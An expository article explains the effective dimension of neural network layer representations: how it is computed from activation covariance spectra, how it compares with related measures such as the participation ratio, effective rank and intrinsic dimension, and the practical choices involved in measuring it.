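# Effective dimension of neural network representations as a measure of computational complexity

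## What it means to count the features in a layer

The effective dimension of a neural network layer estimates how many independent features the layer extracts from its inputs. Each layer turns an input, such as a photograph, into a list of numbers. The list can contain several hundred numbers, but many of them may largely repeat information in the others, so a layer with 512 outputs can behave on a given set of photographs much like a layer with 20. Computing the effective dimension requires only these numbers, not the network's weights or the correct answers. Janik and Witaszczyk (2020) proposed it in *Complexity for deep neural networks and other characteristics of deep feature representations* as a companion to their measure of how nonlinear a network's computation is.

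### Layers, channels and clouds of points

A layer consists of units. Each unit multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple fixed function. In many image networks that function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves a positive sum unchanged and replaces a negative sum with zero. A ReLU unit is therefore either on or off for any given input. The weights and constants are the network's parameters, and training adjusts them until the outputs agree with the labels on a set of examples.

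Without the ReLU, a hundred layers would be equivalent to one. Each layer would only multiply by weights and add, which is a linear operation, and two linear operations in a row equal a single linear operation with different weights.

Networks for images usually arrange their weights in filters. A filter is a small grid of weights, often 3 by 3, that slides across the image and produces one number at each position. Together, these numbers form a channel. For example, a channel might have high values wherever the image contains a vertical edge. Whittaker, Janik and Oz (2023), in *Neural Network Complexity of Chaos and Turbulence*, describe the common layout, in which the image enters as three channels (red, green and blue) and each later layer applies its filters to the previous layer's channels. The grid of positions becomes coarser through the network while the number of channels grows.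 The four stages of their network have 64, 128, 256 and 512 channels. A last linear layer turns the final channels into the probability that the image belongs to a given class.

The numbers that a layer produces for one input are its activations, and the whole list is the layer's representation of that input. This list can be treated as a point in a space with one axis per channel, so two channels give a point on a plane and 64 channels give a point in a 64-dimensional space. A thousand inputs give a cloud of a thousand points. *InTrain* (2026), a method for ranking network designs before training them, starts from this cloud. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (2025) applies the same idea to recordings from biological neurons, using a table with one row for each stimulus and one column for each neuron. In a convolutional layer, each position in the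 image can supply its own point.

### Principal components

The cloud need not fill the space it lies in. For example, if dots are scattered over a slanted sheet of paper in a room, each dot has three coordinates in the room, but two numbers are enough to locate it on the sheet.

Redundant channels produce this situation in a network. Suppose a layer has three channels, where the first two vary independently and the third always equals their sum. Every point then lies on one slanted plane, and the third channel adds no information beyond the first two.

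Principal component analysis finds such flatness without prior knowledge of its direction. The first principal component is the direction in which the cloud has the largest variance, the average squared distance of the points from their mean along that direction. The second is the direction of largest variance among those at right angles to the first, and so on until there are as many components as channels. In the three-channel example, if the first two channels each have a variance of 1, the variances along the three components are 3, 1 and 0. All the channels rise together along the first component, which accounts for three quarters of the total variance. Along the second, one of the first two channels rises while the other falls. The third is perpendicular to the sheet, so the points have no spread along it.

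Counting the directions with any variance gives two features for this layer. On real activations, this method would usually give the full number of channels, because small fluctuations reach nearly every direction. It also doesn't distinguish a long, narrow cloud from a round one. The effective dimension weighs each direction by its share of the variance. It is the exponential of the Shannon entropy of these shares, and for this cloud it is about 1.75. It would be exactly 2 if the two directions had equal variance, and it would fall to 1 as the cloud narrowed to a line. The participation ratio, which *InTrain* uses for the same purpose, gives 1.6.

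"Independent" here means only linearly independent. A channel that is a scaled copy of another adds no new direction, but a channel that is the square of another does, even though its value can be calculated from the first. Similarly, a sheet of paper rolled into a tube extends in three directions, but two coordinates are enough to locate any point on it.

### Separating classes with a flat cut

Two sets of points are linearly separable if a flat cut can put all of one set on one side and all of the other set on the other. In a plane the cut is a straight line, and in three dimensions it is a flat sheet. The last layer of a two-class image classifier makes one such cut by computing a weighted sum and turning it into a probability. The earlier layers therefore have to arrange the points that represent the images so that a flat cut can separate the classes, which spreading the points out does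 not guarantee. Whittaker and colleagues describe the final representation of a two-class network in these terms.

Suppose the red points fill a small disc in the middle of a page and the blue points form a wide ring around it. No straight line separates them. Adding a third coordinate that grows with distance from the centre lifts the ring above the disc, so a horizontal plane can separate them. A linear layer cannot compute such a coordinate, but four ReLU units can. Two of them add up to the absolute value of the horizontal coordinate, and the other two do the same for the vertical coordinate. The sum of all four separates the disc from the ring if the gap between them is wide enough.

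The example suggests why a harder task might need more features, since the network had to build a direction that the input lacked. But once the new coordinate exists, the original two are unnecessary, and a later layer could keep only that one and still classify every point. A layer's feature count therefore depends on its position in the network, which is a reason to measure several layers and not just the last.

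### One network, different tasks

A network's architecture is the number of layers and channels it has and how they connect. Suppose a researcher trains one copy of an architecture to recognise handwritten digits and another to tell cars from trucks. Both copies have the same number of parameters and perform the same arithmetic on each image. Does one need more independent features than the other?

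Accuracy may not show which of two tasks is harder. When Whittaker and colleagues trained networks to pick out images of turbulent fluid, nearly all the networks reached 99% or 100% accuracy after one pass through the training data. The effective dimension can still differ between networks that make equally few mistakes. It measures how many features a trained network has, which may be more than the task requires. Training isn't guaranteed to find the solution with the fewest features, so a network with an effective dimension of 30 may be doing a task that 5 features could do.

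### Origins in circuits and physics

Janik and Witaszczyk were motivated by circuit complexity, the smallest number of elementary operations, called gates, that a circuit needs to perform a task. In *Quantum complexity in gravity, quantum field theory, and quantum information science*, Baiguera, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025) trace physicists' particular interest in this idea to a puzzle about black holes. In some theories, gravity inside a region of spacetime is equivalent to a quantum system without gravity on the region's boundary. The volume of space inside a black hole keeps growing long after every measure of entanglement in the boundary system has levelled off, so entanglement cannot account for the growth. The smallest circuit that could reproduce the system's evolution can keep growing for that long, and physicists proposed that its size corresponds to the volume.

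A neural network resembles a circuit whose gates are ReLU units. Counting the units does not help compare tasks, because every copy of an architecture has the same number. Janik and Witaszczyk instead measured how much the units switch on and off. A unit that is on for every input acts as a linear step, and a unit that is always off contributes nothing, so neither adds nonlinearity. Their main measure, which they call complexity, is the Shannon entropy of the pattern of on and off units. The effective dimension complements it by measuring how far the resulting features are linearly independent. Whittaker and colleagues call the effective dimension a kind of linear complexity, and chose it partly because the entropy of the switching pattern takes a lot of computation.

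A second idea comes from physics, where a system can be studied scale by scale, from fine detail to large structure. A 3 by 3 filter covers a pixel and its immediate neighbours. Two such layers in succession cover a patch 5 pixels wide, three cover 7, and the coarser grid in later stages widens the patch further. Depth therefore corresponds to scale, and the effective dimensions of successive layers give the number of independent features at each scale. Janik and Witaszczyk present this as a way to uncover structure in the dataset itself. The correspondence between depth and scale is loose. Whittaker and colleagues point out that the ReLUs keep the stages from being simple blurrings of the image, and that deep layers can still carry fine-grained information if the task requires it.

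The name and the basic idea predate 2020. Ravichandran, Jain and Rakhlin (2019), in *Using Effective Dimension to Analyze Feature Transformations in Deep Neural Networks*, tracked the effective dimension of one class of images at a time through the layers of a network, using singular value decomposition, a close relative of principal component analysis. Berezniuk, Figalli and colleagues (2020), in *A scale-dependent notion of effective dimension*, cite a 1991 conference paper by Weigend and Rumelhart whose title mentions the effective dimension of "the space of hidden units". Janik and Witaszczyk added the idea of pairing effective dimension with a measure of nonlinearity and using both to compare datasets.

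### Three meanings of complexity

The word "complexity" in the title of their paper invites misreading, because it has at least three established uses.

In statistical learning theory, complexity refers to the richness of a class of models. The number of parameters is a rough measure of this richness, and the VC (Vapnik–Chervonenkis) dimension is a more exact one. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way using two labels. Straight lines in a plane can produce all eight labelings of three suitably placed points, but they cannot produce all sixteen labelings of any four points, so their VC dimension is 3. *Model Complexity of Deep Learning* (Hu, Chu and colleagues, 2021) calls the richness of a class of models its expressive capacity.

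Computer scientists more often use "complexity" to mean either the number of steps an algorithm takes or the fewest gates a circuit needs to perform a computation. Baiguera and colleagues warn that these two measures are easy to confuse.

The effective dimension concerns what a task requires of a particular trained network, which differs from the network's expressive capacity. Hu and colleagues illustrate the difference with the formula *ax*² + *bx* + *c*, which can express any quadratic curve but becomes the straight line *x* + 1 when *a* = 0 and *b* = *c* = 1. Likewise, they note, the same architecture and training procedure yield a much simpler function on data whose classes a flat boundary can separate than on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Their notion of complexity applies to the function from input to output, whereas the effective dimension describes the activations in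 between.

Holding the architecture fixed removes the other two meanings of complexity from the comparison, because the parameter count, the VC dimension and the arithmetic per image are then the same for every task. The feature count still depends jointly on the data, the architecture and the training run, and a low count does not guarantee that an efficient algorithm for the task exists. Whittaker and colleagues put "computational complexity" in quotation marks when they apply the phrase to their own results.

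### Effective dimension of the parameters

A separate literature uses "effective dimension" for the parameters of a model. *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models* (Maddox, Benton and Wilson, 2020) follows David MacKay's 1992 work and measures how sharply the training loss curves when the weights move. Each direction of strong curvature adds nearly 1 to the total and each flat direction adds nearly 0, so the sum estimates how many directions in weight space the data determine. *Effective dimension of machine learning models* (Abbas, Sutter and colleagues, 2021) estimates the number of active parameters from the Fisher information, which measures how strongly the model's predicted probabilities respond to changes in the parameters. Berezniuk and colleagues had given an earlier form of that definition. *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models* (Muta and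 Imaizumi, 2026) relates the curvature and Fisher versions. All of these describe a space with one axis per parameter, while the effective dimension of a representation describes a space with one axis per channel. Confusing the two can reverse a conclusion. When two models fit the training data equally well, Maddox and colleagues expect the one with the lower effective dimension to perform better on new data. *On the Relationship Between Representation Geometry and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (Yadav, 2026), however, found that image classifiers with a higher participation ratio in their final representation, which Yadav also calls effective dimension, tended to be more accurate.

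## The formula, and other formulas for the same idea

The first step in computing a layer's effective dimension is to run many samples through the network and record the layer's activations in a table with one row per sample and one column per channel. This table is the activation matrix.

### From the activation matrix to one number

Subtracting each column's mean centres the cloud of points at the origin. For every pair of channels, the researcher then multiplies the two columns entry by entry and averages the products to get the covariance. The covariance is positive if the channels tend to rise together, negative if one tends to rise as the other falls, and zero if they are uncorrelated. The covariance of a channel with itself is its variance. The covariances form a square table called the covariance matrix. For the three-channel layer described earlier, whose third channel is the sum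 of the other two, the rows of the matrix are (1, 0, 1), (0, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 2).

Multiplying a matrix by a vector usually changes the vector's direction. An eigenvector is a vector that the matrix only multiplies by a number, called its eigenvalue. In the example, (1, 1, 2) becomes (3, 3, 6), so its eigenvalue is 3. The vector (1, −1, 0) stays the same, so its eigenvalue is 1, and (1, 1, −1) becomes (0, 0, 0), so its eigenvalue is 0. The eigenvectors of a covariance matrix are the principal components, and the eigenvalues are the variances along them.

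Dividing each eigenvalue by the sum of all the eigenvalues gives the variance ratios *r*ᵢ, which are 0.75, 0.25 and 0 here. Two steps remain:

*S* = −Σ *r*ᵢ log *r*ᵢ

effective dimension = exp(*S*)

The sum runs over all the principal components, the logarithm is natural, and a ratio of zero adds nothing. *S* is the Shannon entropy, which normally measures the uncertainty of a random draw. When *k* outcomes are equally likely, the entropy is log *k*, so its exponential is *k*. The principal components are not random outcomes, and Janik and Witaszczyk say that treating the ratios as probabilities is a formal device. In the example, *S* is 0.56, and its exponential is the 1.75 given earlier.

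The effective dimension is also the geometric mean of the numbers 1/*r*ᵢ, with each direction weighted by its variance ratio *r*ᵢ. Each 1/*r*ᵢ is the number of directions there would be if they all had the same share of the variance as direction *i*, so a direction with one eighth of the variance gives eight. In the example, the numbers are 1.33 and 4, and their weighted geometric mean is 1.75.

### Properties

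If *K* directions have equal variance and the rest have none, every implied number is *K*, so their average is also *K*. Janik and Witaszczyk picture this case as a *K*-dimensional ball inside the larger space of activations. If the variance in one of the *K* directions gradually shrinks to zero, the effective dimension falls continuously from *K* to *K* − 1.

The effective dimension always lies between 1 and the number of channels. No ratio *r*ᵢ exceeds 1, so no implied number 1/*r*ᵢ is below 1, and their average equals 1 only when a single direction holds all the variance. The upper limit holds because a geometric mean never exceeds the arithmetic mean with the same weights. The arithmetic mean here is the sum of *r*ᵢ × 1/*r*ᵢ, which adds 1 for each direction that has any variance. The effective dimension therefore cannot exceed the number of such directions, which is the rank of the covariance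 matrix and is at most the number of channels.

Rotating the cloud doesn't change the effective dimension, because the principal components rotate with it and the variances along them stay the same. A rotation can replace the channels with mixtures of themselves, so the effective dimension doesn't depend on whether each feature has its own channel. Multiplying all the activations by the same number doesn't change it either. For example, doubling them multiplies every eigenvalue by four, and the factor cancels in the ratios. Rescaling a single channel does change the effective dimension, which causes difficulties discussed later.

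The overall scale cancels, so the effective dimension doesn't measure how tightly the points cluster. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) asked 15 language models for 50 metaphors on each of twelve topics and converted every response into a vector. Within each model, the metaphors about time lay closer together than those on any other topic, since most of them compared time to a river. Yet time had the second-highest effective dimension of the twelve topics, because the small remaining differences between the responses pointed in many directions.

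### Four rules, two spectra

Other formulas turn the same spectrum into a count, and their results can differ widely. For example, a layer might have variance ratios of 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.125.

- **Entropy.** The implied numbers are 2, 4, 8 and 8. Their weighted geometric mean is 2^0.5 × 4^0.25 × 8^0.25 = 2^1.75, or 3.36.
- **Participation ratio.** This is the squared sum of the eigenvalues divided by the sum of their squares. When the eigenvalues are already shares that sum to 1, it is 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares, which gives 1/0.34375, or 2.91.
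- **Threshold count.** The running total of the shares is 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and 1. Reaching 90% takes all 4 components.
- **Entropy of singular values.** The singular values of the centred activation matrix are proportional to the square roots of the eigenvalues. The roots are 0.71, 0.5, 0.35 and 0.35, and dividing by their sum gives shares of 0.37, 0.26, 0.18 and 0.18. The exponential of the entropy of these shares is 3.83.

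These answers are all between 2.9 and 4, so a researcher might regard the choice of formula as a matter of taste. The next example is a spectrum with a long tail, in which one direction holds 90% of the variance and 100 others hold 0.1% each.

| Rule | 0.5, 0.25, 0.125, 0.125 | One direction with 90%, 100 with 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of variance ratios | 3.36 | 2.2 |
| Participation ratio | 2.91 | 1.2 |
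| Threshold count at 90% | 4 | 1 |
| Threshold count at 95% | 4 | 51 |
| Entropy of singular values | 3.83 | 59 |

The rules disagree because they weight the hundred weak directions differently. The participation ratio squares each direction's share of the variance, which turns 0.001 into a millionth, so the weak directions add almost nothing to the sum. The entropy gives each of them a little more weight. The threshold count gives equal weight to every direction needed to reach the target, however weak it is. Using singular values, which are proportional to the square roots of the variances, narrows the gap between strong and weak directions. The dominant direction has 900 times the variance of each weak one but only 30 times the singular value, so together the weak directions hold 77% of the singular-value total.

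Real spectra often have long tails. When Schaeffer and colleagues pooled the 750 metaphors on each topic, the effective dimension averaged about 44 and the participation ratio about 14. Reaching 90% of the variance took 60 to 110 components, depending on the topic.

### A single family

The entropy form and the participation ratio both belong to a family that the mathematician Alfréd Rényi introduced in 1961. For a chosen order *q*, the count is

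(Σ *r*ᵢ^*q*)^(1/(1−*q*))

At order 0, every direction with any variance adds 1, so the result is the rank. As *q* approaches 1, the formula approaches the exponential of the Shannon entropy. Order 2 gives the participation ratio. As *q* grows without limit, only the largest share matters, and the count approaches the total variance divided by the largest eigenvalue. These four cases are the arithmetic mean, geometric mean, harmonic mean and minimum of the implied numbers. The count never increases with *q*. At these four orders, it is 4, 3.36, 2.91 and 2 for the four-direction spectrum, and 101, 2.2, 1.2 and 1.1 for the long tail. The threshold count is not a member of this family.

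The participation ratio came into this field from physics. *Differential Functionalism* (2026) traces its inverse to the study of Anderson localisation, where physicists ask whether an electron's wave spreads over a whole material or stays on a few sites. The same work rewrites the ratio as the rank divided by 1 + *s*²/*μ*², where *μ* is the mean and *s*² the variance of the non-zero eigenvalues. The ratio therefore equals the rank when these eigenvalues are all equal, and falls further below it the more they vary relative to their mean.

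In *Effective Dimensionality*, a tutorial for psychologists, Del Giudice (2020) recommends order 1 (the entropy form) for general use and order 2 (the participation ratio) as a conservative lower estimate. He advises against the largest-eigenvalue version because it overlooks too much. It gives 2 both for eigenvalues of 2, 2, 0, 0 and for eigenvalues of 2, 1, 1, 0, although the second set has three active directions. His main example is a personality questionnaire that scored 617,180 Americans on 30 narrow traits. The entropy form gives 17.5 dimensions for these data, the participation ratio 10.8 and the largest-eigenvalue version 4.4.

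Order 2, the participation ratio, is better for some uses. *BenchScope* (2026) uses it to find how many independent abilities a collection of AI tests measures. Overcounting would make a narrow collection look broad, so a formula that errs on the low side is safer.

The order can also change the conclusion of an experiment. Jha and Reagen (2026), in *Same Architecture, Different Capacity*, trained small language models whose internal layers ranged from one to eight times the model's main width. With a common training algorithm called AdamW, the entropy count grew as the width to the power 0.66 and the participation ratio as the width to the power 0.29, so doubling the width increased them by about 58% and 22%. After twice as much training, the exponents were 0.58 and 0.03. Wider layers still gained many directions by the entropy count but almost none by the participation ratio, because the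 extra width had mostly added weak directions. The participation ratios fitted a power law poorly in both cases, so their exponents are only rough, but the two measures clearly diverged.

Papers use the same name for different formulas, so two papers that report an effective dimension of 12 may be describing very different spectra. *Differential Functionalism* calls the participation ratio "effective rank", a term that usually means the entropy form. *Covariance Kernels on Unordered Pair Spaces* (2026) uses "effective dimension" for the total variance divided by the largest eigenvalue, and calls the entropy form "entropy effective rank".

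### The effective rank and its rediscoveries

The formula that Janik and Witaszczyk presented as new was at least thirteen years old. *The Effective Rank* (Roy and Vetterli, 2007) had defined the same quantity for signal processing. Roy and Vetterli studied problems where the right setting of some parameter makes a matrix lose rank. Rank is a whole number, so it jumps instead of falling gradually, and the usual numerical methods, which follow a slope downhill, cannot minimise it. People usually minimised one particular singular value instead, but this requires knowing the final rank in advance and is sensitive to noise.

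Roy and Vetterli instead divided all the singular values of the matrix by their sum and took the exponential of the entropy. The result, the effective rank, can take any value from 1 up to the rank. They illustrated it with a 4 by 4 covariance matrix in which a single number *ρ* determines the correlation between variables. The rank is 4 for every *ρ* between −1 and 1, but the effective rank is 4 when *ρ* is zero, about 3.1 when *ρ* is 0.5, and close to 1 when the variables nearly coincide. In a test on locating sources of diffusion, both methods found the right parameter from clean data. With a little noise, the method based on a single singular value gave almost no indication of the answer, while the effective rank still worked.

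They also used a 1960 result by L. L. Campbell to interpret fractional values. If we take *R* independent random vectors with the given covariance matrix and form every product of one principal component from each, four components give 4^*R* products, but most have negligible variance. Campbell showed that as *R* grows, the number of products needed for an accurate approximation approaches the effective rank to the power *R*. For the four-direction spectrum, about 3.36^*R* of the 4^*R* products are needed. An effective dimension of 3.36 is therefore the average number of significant directions per vector when *R* is large.

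The singular values of a covariance matrix are its eigenvalues, so the effective dimension of a layer is exactly the effective rank of its covariance matrix. The effective rank of the activation matrix is different, because that matrix's singular values are proportional to the square roots of those eigenvalues. For the long tail in the table above, the effective rank is 2.2 for the covariance matrix and 59 for the activation matrix.

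Researchers in self-supervised learning adopted the square-root version. A self-supervised network learns from unlabelled images, for example by producing similar outputs for two altered copies of the same picture. Training can fail by squeezing all the outputs into a few directions, which is hard to notice without labels. In *RankMe*, Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues (2022) applied Roy and Vetterli's formula directly to the matrix of outputs. Across 110 networks and five training methods, this number helped them choose training settings nearly as well as labelled data did. A high value was necessary but not sufficient for good performance, and they advise using it only to compare runs of the same method. Their formula also does not subtract the mean, so it would not be interchangeable with the effective dimension even without the square roots.

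The idea also appears in other fields. Del Giudice found that ecologists had used the same calculation for decades to count the "effective number of species" in a habitat, with each species' share of the population in place of a variance ratio. Cangelosi and Goriely published it for genetic data in 2007 as the "information dimension", and Gnedenko and Yelnik derived it again in 2016.

### What is gained and lost without a threshold

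Janik and Witaszczyk chose the entropy form because a threshold is an arbitrary extra parameter. For the long tail, a threshold of 90% gives 1 direction, 91% gives 11 and 95% gives 51, and nothing in the data favours one of these percentages. *It's the Geometry, Not the Model* (2026), a study of connections between brain regions, uses the entropy form because it responds smoothly to how concentrated the spectrum is, which makes results from different datasets easier to compare. *Transferable reconstruction of equilibria in network dynamics from sentinel nodes* (2026) keeps a threshold count as its main measure, but also reports the entropy form and the largest-eigenvalue version as a check on the arbitrary cut.

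The entropy form has no threshold, but its use of order 1 is still somewhat arbitrary, because order 2 needs no threshold either. *Mutual information and task-relevant latent dimensionality* (2026), which uses a participation ratio of singular values, describes the formula as a choice of how to filter the spectrum. The advantage over a threshold is that everyone can share order 1 as a convention, whereas a good threshold for one dataset may be a bad one for another.

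A researcher can also use a threshold count to decide how many directions to keep. With a count of 51 at 95%, keeping only 51 directions loses 5% of the variance. The entropy form gives an effective dimension of 2.2 for the same data, but this does not mean that two or three directions are enough for any particular purpose. The effective dimension also does not describe the shape of the cloud. Del Giudice warns that an ellipsoid with spread along all three axes can have an effective dimension of exactly 2 without resembling a flat disc.

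The formula's biggest drawback is that it also counts noise. Suppose a layer has ten equally strong features, and noise spreads evenly over 500 other directions. If the noise holds 1% of the variance, the effective dimension rises from 10 to 11. If it holds 10%, the effective dimension is about 20, while the participation ratio is only 12.3. A 90% variance threshold would give exactly 10, but a 95% threshold would give 260. In Del Giudice's questionnaire data, the entropy count fell from 17.5 to 10.4 after he used a statistical model to remove measurement error from the correlations. The tail of a network's spectrum might be noise or fine detail that the network uses, and the formula cannot distinguish them. A small sample usually makes the count too low, as the next section explains.

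### Straight and curved dimensions

All the formulas so far measure variance along straight directions. For points spread evenly around a circle, the horizontal and vertical coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance, so each accounts for half the total variance and the effective dimension is 2. But the intrinsic dimension, the number of coordinates needed to locate a point within the set, is 1, because the angle alone locates any point on the circle.

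Effective dimension can exceed intrinsic dimension by any amount. For example, mapping each angle *θ* to the twenty numbers cos *θ*, sin *θ*, cos 2*θ*, sin 2*θ* and so on up to cos 10*θ* and sin 10*θ* gives coordinates that are uncorrelated and have equal variance. The effective dimension is therefore 20, although the points still lie on a single closed curve. Effective dimension can also be smaller than intrinsic dimension, as with points that fill a long, thin ellipse, which have an intrinsic dimension of 2 and an effective dimension not far above 1. Del Giudice concludes that neither quantity approximates the other. Neuroscientists draw a similar distinction, and *Interpreting neural computations by examining intrinsic and embedding dimensionality of neural activity* (2021) recommends measuring both kinds of dimension in brain recordings.

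Estimating the intrinsic dimension requires looking at small neighbourhoods, where a curve is nearly straight. The best-known method for neural networks is TwoNN ("two nearest neighbours"), which Facco, d'Errico and colleagues introduced in *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information* (2017). It uses only the distances from each point to its nearest neighbour, *r*₁, and its second nearest, *r*₂.

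Suppose the data lie on a surface of dimension *d* and are evenly dense around a given point, at least as far as its second-nearest neighbour. If the two nearest neighbours are at distances *r*₁ and *r*₂, the nearest is equally likely to be anywhere inside the ball of radius *r*₂ around the point. A ball with half the radius has (1/2)^*d* of the volume, so this is the probability that *r*₂ is more than twice *r*₁. It is one half on a line, one quarter on a plane and about one in a thousand in ten dimensions. More generally, *r*₂/*r*₁ exceeds any number *x* ≥ 1 with probability *x*^−*d*. The density cancels out because it affects both distances equally.

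To estimate *d*, the procedure computes the ratio for every point, sorts the ratios and finds what fraction of them exceeds each value. Plotting the negative logarithm of that fraction against the logarithm of the ratio should give a straight line through the origin with slope *d*. Facco and colleagues obtained 2.01 on 2,500 points from a Swiss roll, a flat sheet rolled into a spiral, and 14.09 on a 14-dimensional cube. A 20-dimensional cloud with extreme outliers first gave 6.05, far too low, because a few points had very large ratios. Leaving out the 10% of points with the largest ratios brought the estimate to 22.16, and Facco and colleagues made this a standard step.

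*Patnaik-Pearson intrinsic dimension for internal representations of neural networks* (Hadfield, 2026) links the two kinds of measure. Hadfield approximated the distances between points in a cloud with a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution along each axis, and showed that TwoNN should give roughly a participation ratio. His version uses singular values, so it is the member of Rényi's family with order one half. The approximation can be loose. For 1,000 points in a plane, TwoNN gave 1.942 and Hadfield's measure gave 1.514. He suggests that his measure describes the cloud as a whole and TwoNN its local structure. In this example, TwoNN was close to 2 because nearby points spread out in both directions, while Hadfield's measure was lower because the cloud as a whole was wider in one direction than the other.

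TwoNN has no variance threshold, but its estimate depends on the distance between neighbours, and therefore on the number of points. Facco and colleagues took 50,000 points on a plane and added slight noise in 20 other directions. Samples of around 1,000 points gave an estimate of 2, because neighbours were much farther apart than the noise was thick. In larger samples, neighbours were close enough for the noise to matter, and the estimate rose. They recommend repeating the estimate on samples of different sizes and looking for a range where it stays constant. *Distributional Results for Model-Based Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (Denti, Doimo and colleagues, 2021) extends the method to more distant neighbours, which makes it less sensitive to noise and lets a researcher vary the scale directly.

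## Measuring effective dimension in an intermediate layer

The effective dimension depends on which numbers the researcher puts in the activation matrix before applying the formula. The steps below follow Janik and Witaszczyk. Whittaker and colleagues used nearly the same procedure.

1. Train the network, then choose a layer and the exact point in it at which to read the activations.
2. Run images through the network that it did not see in training.
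3. Record the activations in a table with one column per channel. In a convolutional layer, each position of each image gets its own row.
4. Subtract each column's mean.
5. Compute the covariance matrix, its eigenvalues and the exponential of the entropy of the variance ratios.
6. Train the network again from different random starting weights, repeat the measurement, and report the average and the spread.

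### Choices within the steps

Janik and Witaszczyk's network, ResNet-56, consists mainly of 27 cells. Each cell passes its input through two convolutional layers with a ReLU between them, adds the original input to the result through a skip connection, and applies a second ReLU. Janik and Witaszczyk read the activations after this second ReLU. These activations are the next cell's input, so they measure each cell as one unit.

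Measuring activations before the ReLU instead of after it can give a different effective dimension. Suppose two units compute *x* and −*x*, where *x* has a bell-shaped distribution around zero. Before the ReLU, the points lie on a line and the effective dimension is 1. After the ReLU, one unit outputs the positive part of *x* and the other the negative part, so the points lie along two perpendicular half-lines and the effective dimension is about 1.8.

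For the data in step 2, Janik and Witaszczyk used the standard test set of each image collection, except for networks that had memorised random labels, which they measured on 10,000 of the training images. Whittaker and colleagues set aside 1,000 images from each class.

Centring (step 4) matters most after a ReLU, because the activations are never negative and their mean can be far from zero. For 50 uncorrelated channels that each have a mean of 1 and a variance of 1, the effective dimension is 50. Without centring it would be about 13, because the direction from the origin to the mean would account for half the total. Neuroscientists sometimes subtract each input's mean across the units instead. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* calls the two results "neuron dimensionality" and "task dimensionality", and recommends centring the columns when studying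 how a set of inputs is represented.

The activation matrix can have millions of rows, but a researcher doesn't have to store it. The covariance matrix of 64 channels has only 64 × 64 entries, and a program can update it after each batch of images.

Step 6 is necessary because the results can vary a lot between runs. Whittaker and colleagues trained five copies of a network to tell turbulence from chaos, and at the second stage the effective dimension averaged 9.3 with a standard deviation of 6.8. They had already added a small weight decay, a penalty on large weights, to reduce this variation.

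### Image positions as samples

A convolutional layer produces *C* channels at each of *H* × *W* positions for each of *N* images. Janik and Witaszczyk rearrange this four-dimensional block of numbers into a flat table:

*N* × *H* × *W* × *C* → (*N*·*H*·*W*) × *C*

For example, the last cells of ResNet-56 have 64 channels on an 8 by 8 grid, so 10,000 images give a table with 640,000 rows and 64 columns. Each position in each image gets its own row because a filter performs the same computation at every position and receives only a small patch each time. The table does not record which image or position a row came from.

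Another option is to average each channel over all positions first, which leaves one row per image. In *Spectral Analysis of Latent Representations* (2019), Shenk, Richter and colleagues did this so that images and layers of any size would give rows of the same length. They then counted the principal components needed to reach 99% of the variance and divided by the number of channels. They acknowledged that averaging assumes each feature is equally active all over the image, which is not always true. Janik and Witaszczyk considered the averaging a bigger difference from their own method than the variance threshold.

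The two tables give different answers because a channel's variance over all positions of all images has two sources. Some of it is variance between images, meaning that the channel's average differs from one image to another. The rest is variance within images, as the channel rises and falls around each image's own average. Covariances split in the same way:

covariance over all positions = between-image covariance + within-image covariance

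Averaging over positions first removes the within-image covariance entirely.

Averaging each channel over positions can make the effective dimension smaller. Suppose one channel responds to overall brightness, which differs between images but not within them. Four other channels respond to edges in four directions, and every image contains the same amount of each kind of edge. If the five channels are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1, the effective dimension computed from the table of positions is 5. After averaging, each edge channel has the same value for every image, so only brightness varies and the effective dimension is 1.

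Averaging over the positions in each image can also increase the effective dimension. Suppose ten uncorrelated channels each have a variance of 0.1 between images and none within them, while an eleventh has a variance of 9 within images and the same average in every image. Computed over all positions, the effective dimension is 1.7, because the eleventh channel has most of the variance. Averaging removes that channel's variance and leaves ten channels with equal variance, so the effective dimension rises to 10.

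The two methods would give the same result if the positions in an image were independent draws from the same distribution. Averaging would then shrink all the variances by the same factor, which cancels in the ratios. Real images have objects and backgrounds, so the methods usually give different results, but both are valid. ResNet-56 averages over positions just before its final linear layer, so averaging the last cell's output describes that layer's input. The table of positions describes what the filters compute.

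Janik and Witaszczyk tried a third arrangement, which takes one fixed position from each image. In a small network trained on handwritten digits, two positions in the same layer gave different effective dimensions, but the values rose and fell together during training.

### Choosing a token

Language models split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each layer produces one list of activations per token. Using every token as a row is similar to using every image position. It gives long sentences more weight than short ones and mixes differences between words in a sentence with differences between sentences.

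A researcher who wants one row per sentence can average the activations of its tokens or use only those of the last token. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* uses the last token because the sentences differ in length. In a model that reads from left to right, the last token is also the only one whose activations can depend on the whole sentence.

Each row can also represent a token in the vocabulary. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), a study of transformers, uses each token's average activation over many contexts as its row. Because the number of contexts is limited, these averages contain random error, which adds roughly equal variance in every direction and makes the participation ratio too high. The added variance differed by a factor of 700 between networks trained from different random seeds, so the error did not affect them equally. To remove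 it, the study splits the contexts into two halves and computes the covariance between the two sets of averages. The errors in the two halves are independent, so they cancel on average.

### Too few samples

A small number of samples has the opposite effect. With three inputs, the centred points lie on a plane, so no formula can give more than 2 dimensions, however many the layer has. The bias persists with larger samples. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* derives its size for the participation ratio. If *P* is the number of inputs, *Q* the number of recorded units, and "naive" the participation ratio computed directly from the table, then on average

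1/naive ≈ 1/*P* + 1/*Q* + 1/true

The reciprocal of the naive value is the sum of the reciprocals of the true value, the number of recorded units and the number of inputs, so the naive value is always lower than the smallest of the three. If the true value is 50 and a researcher records 100 units for 200 inputs, the sum is 0.02 + 0.01 + 0.005 = 0.035, and the naive value is about 29.

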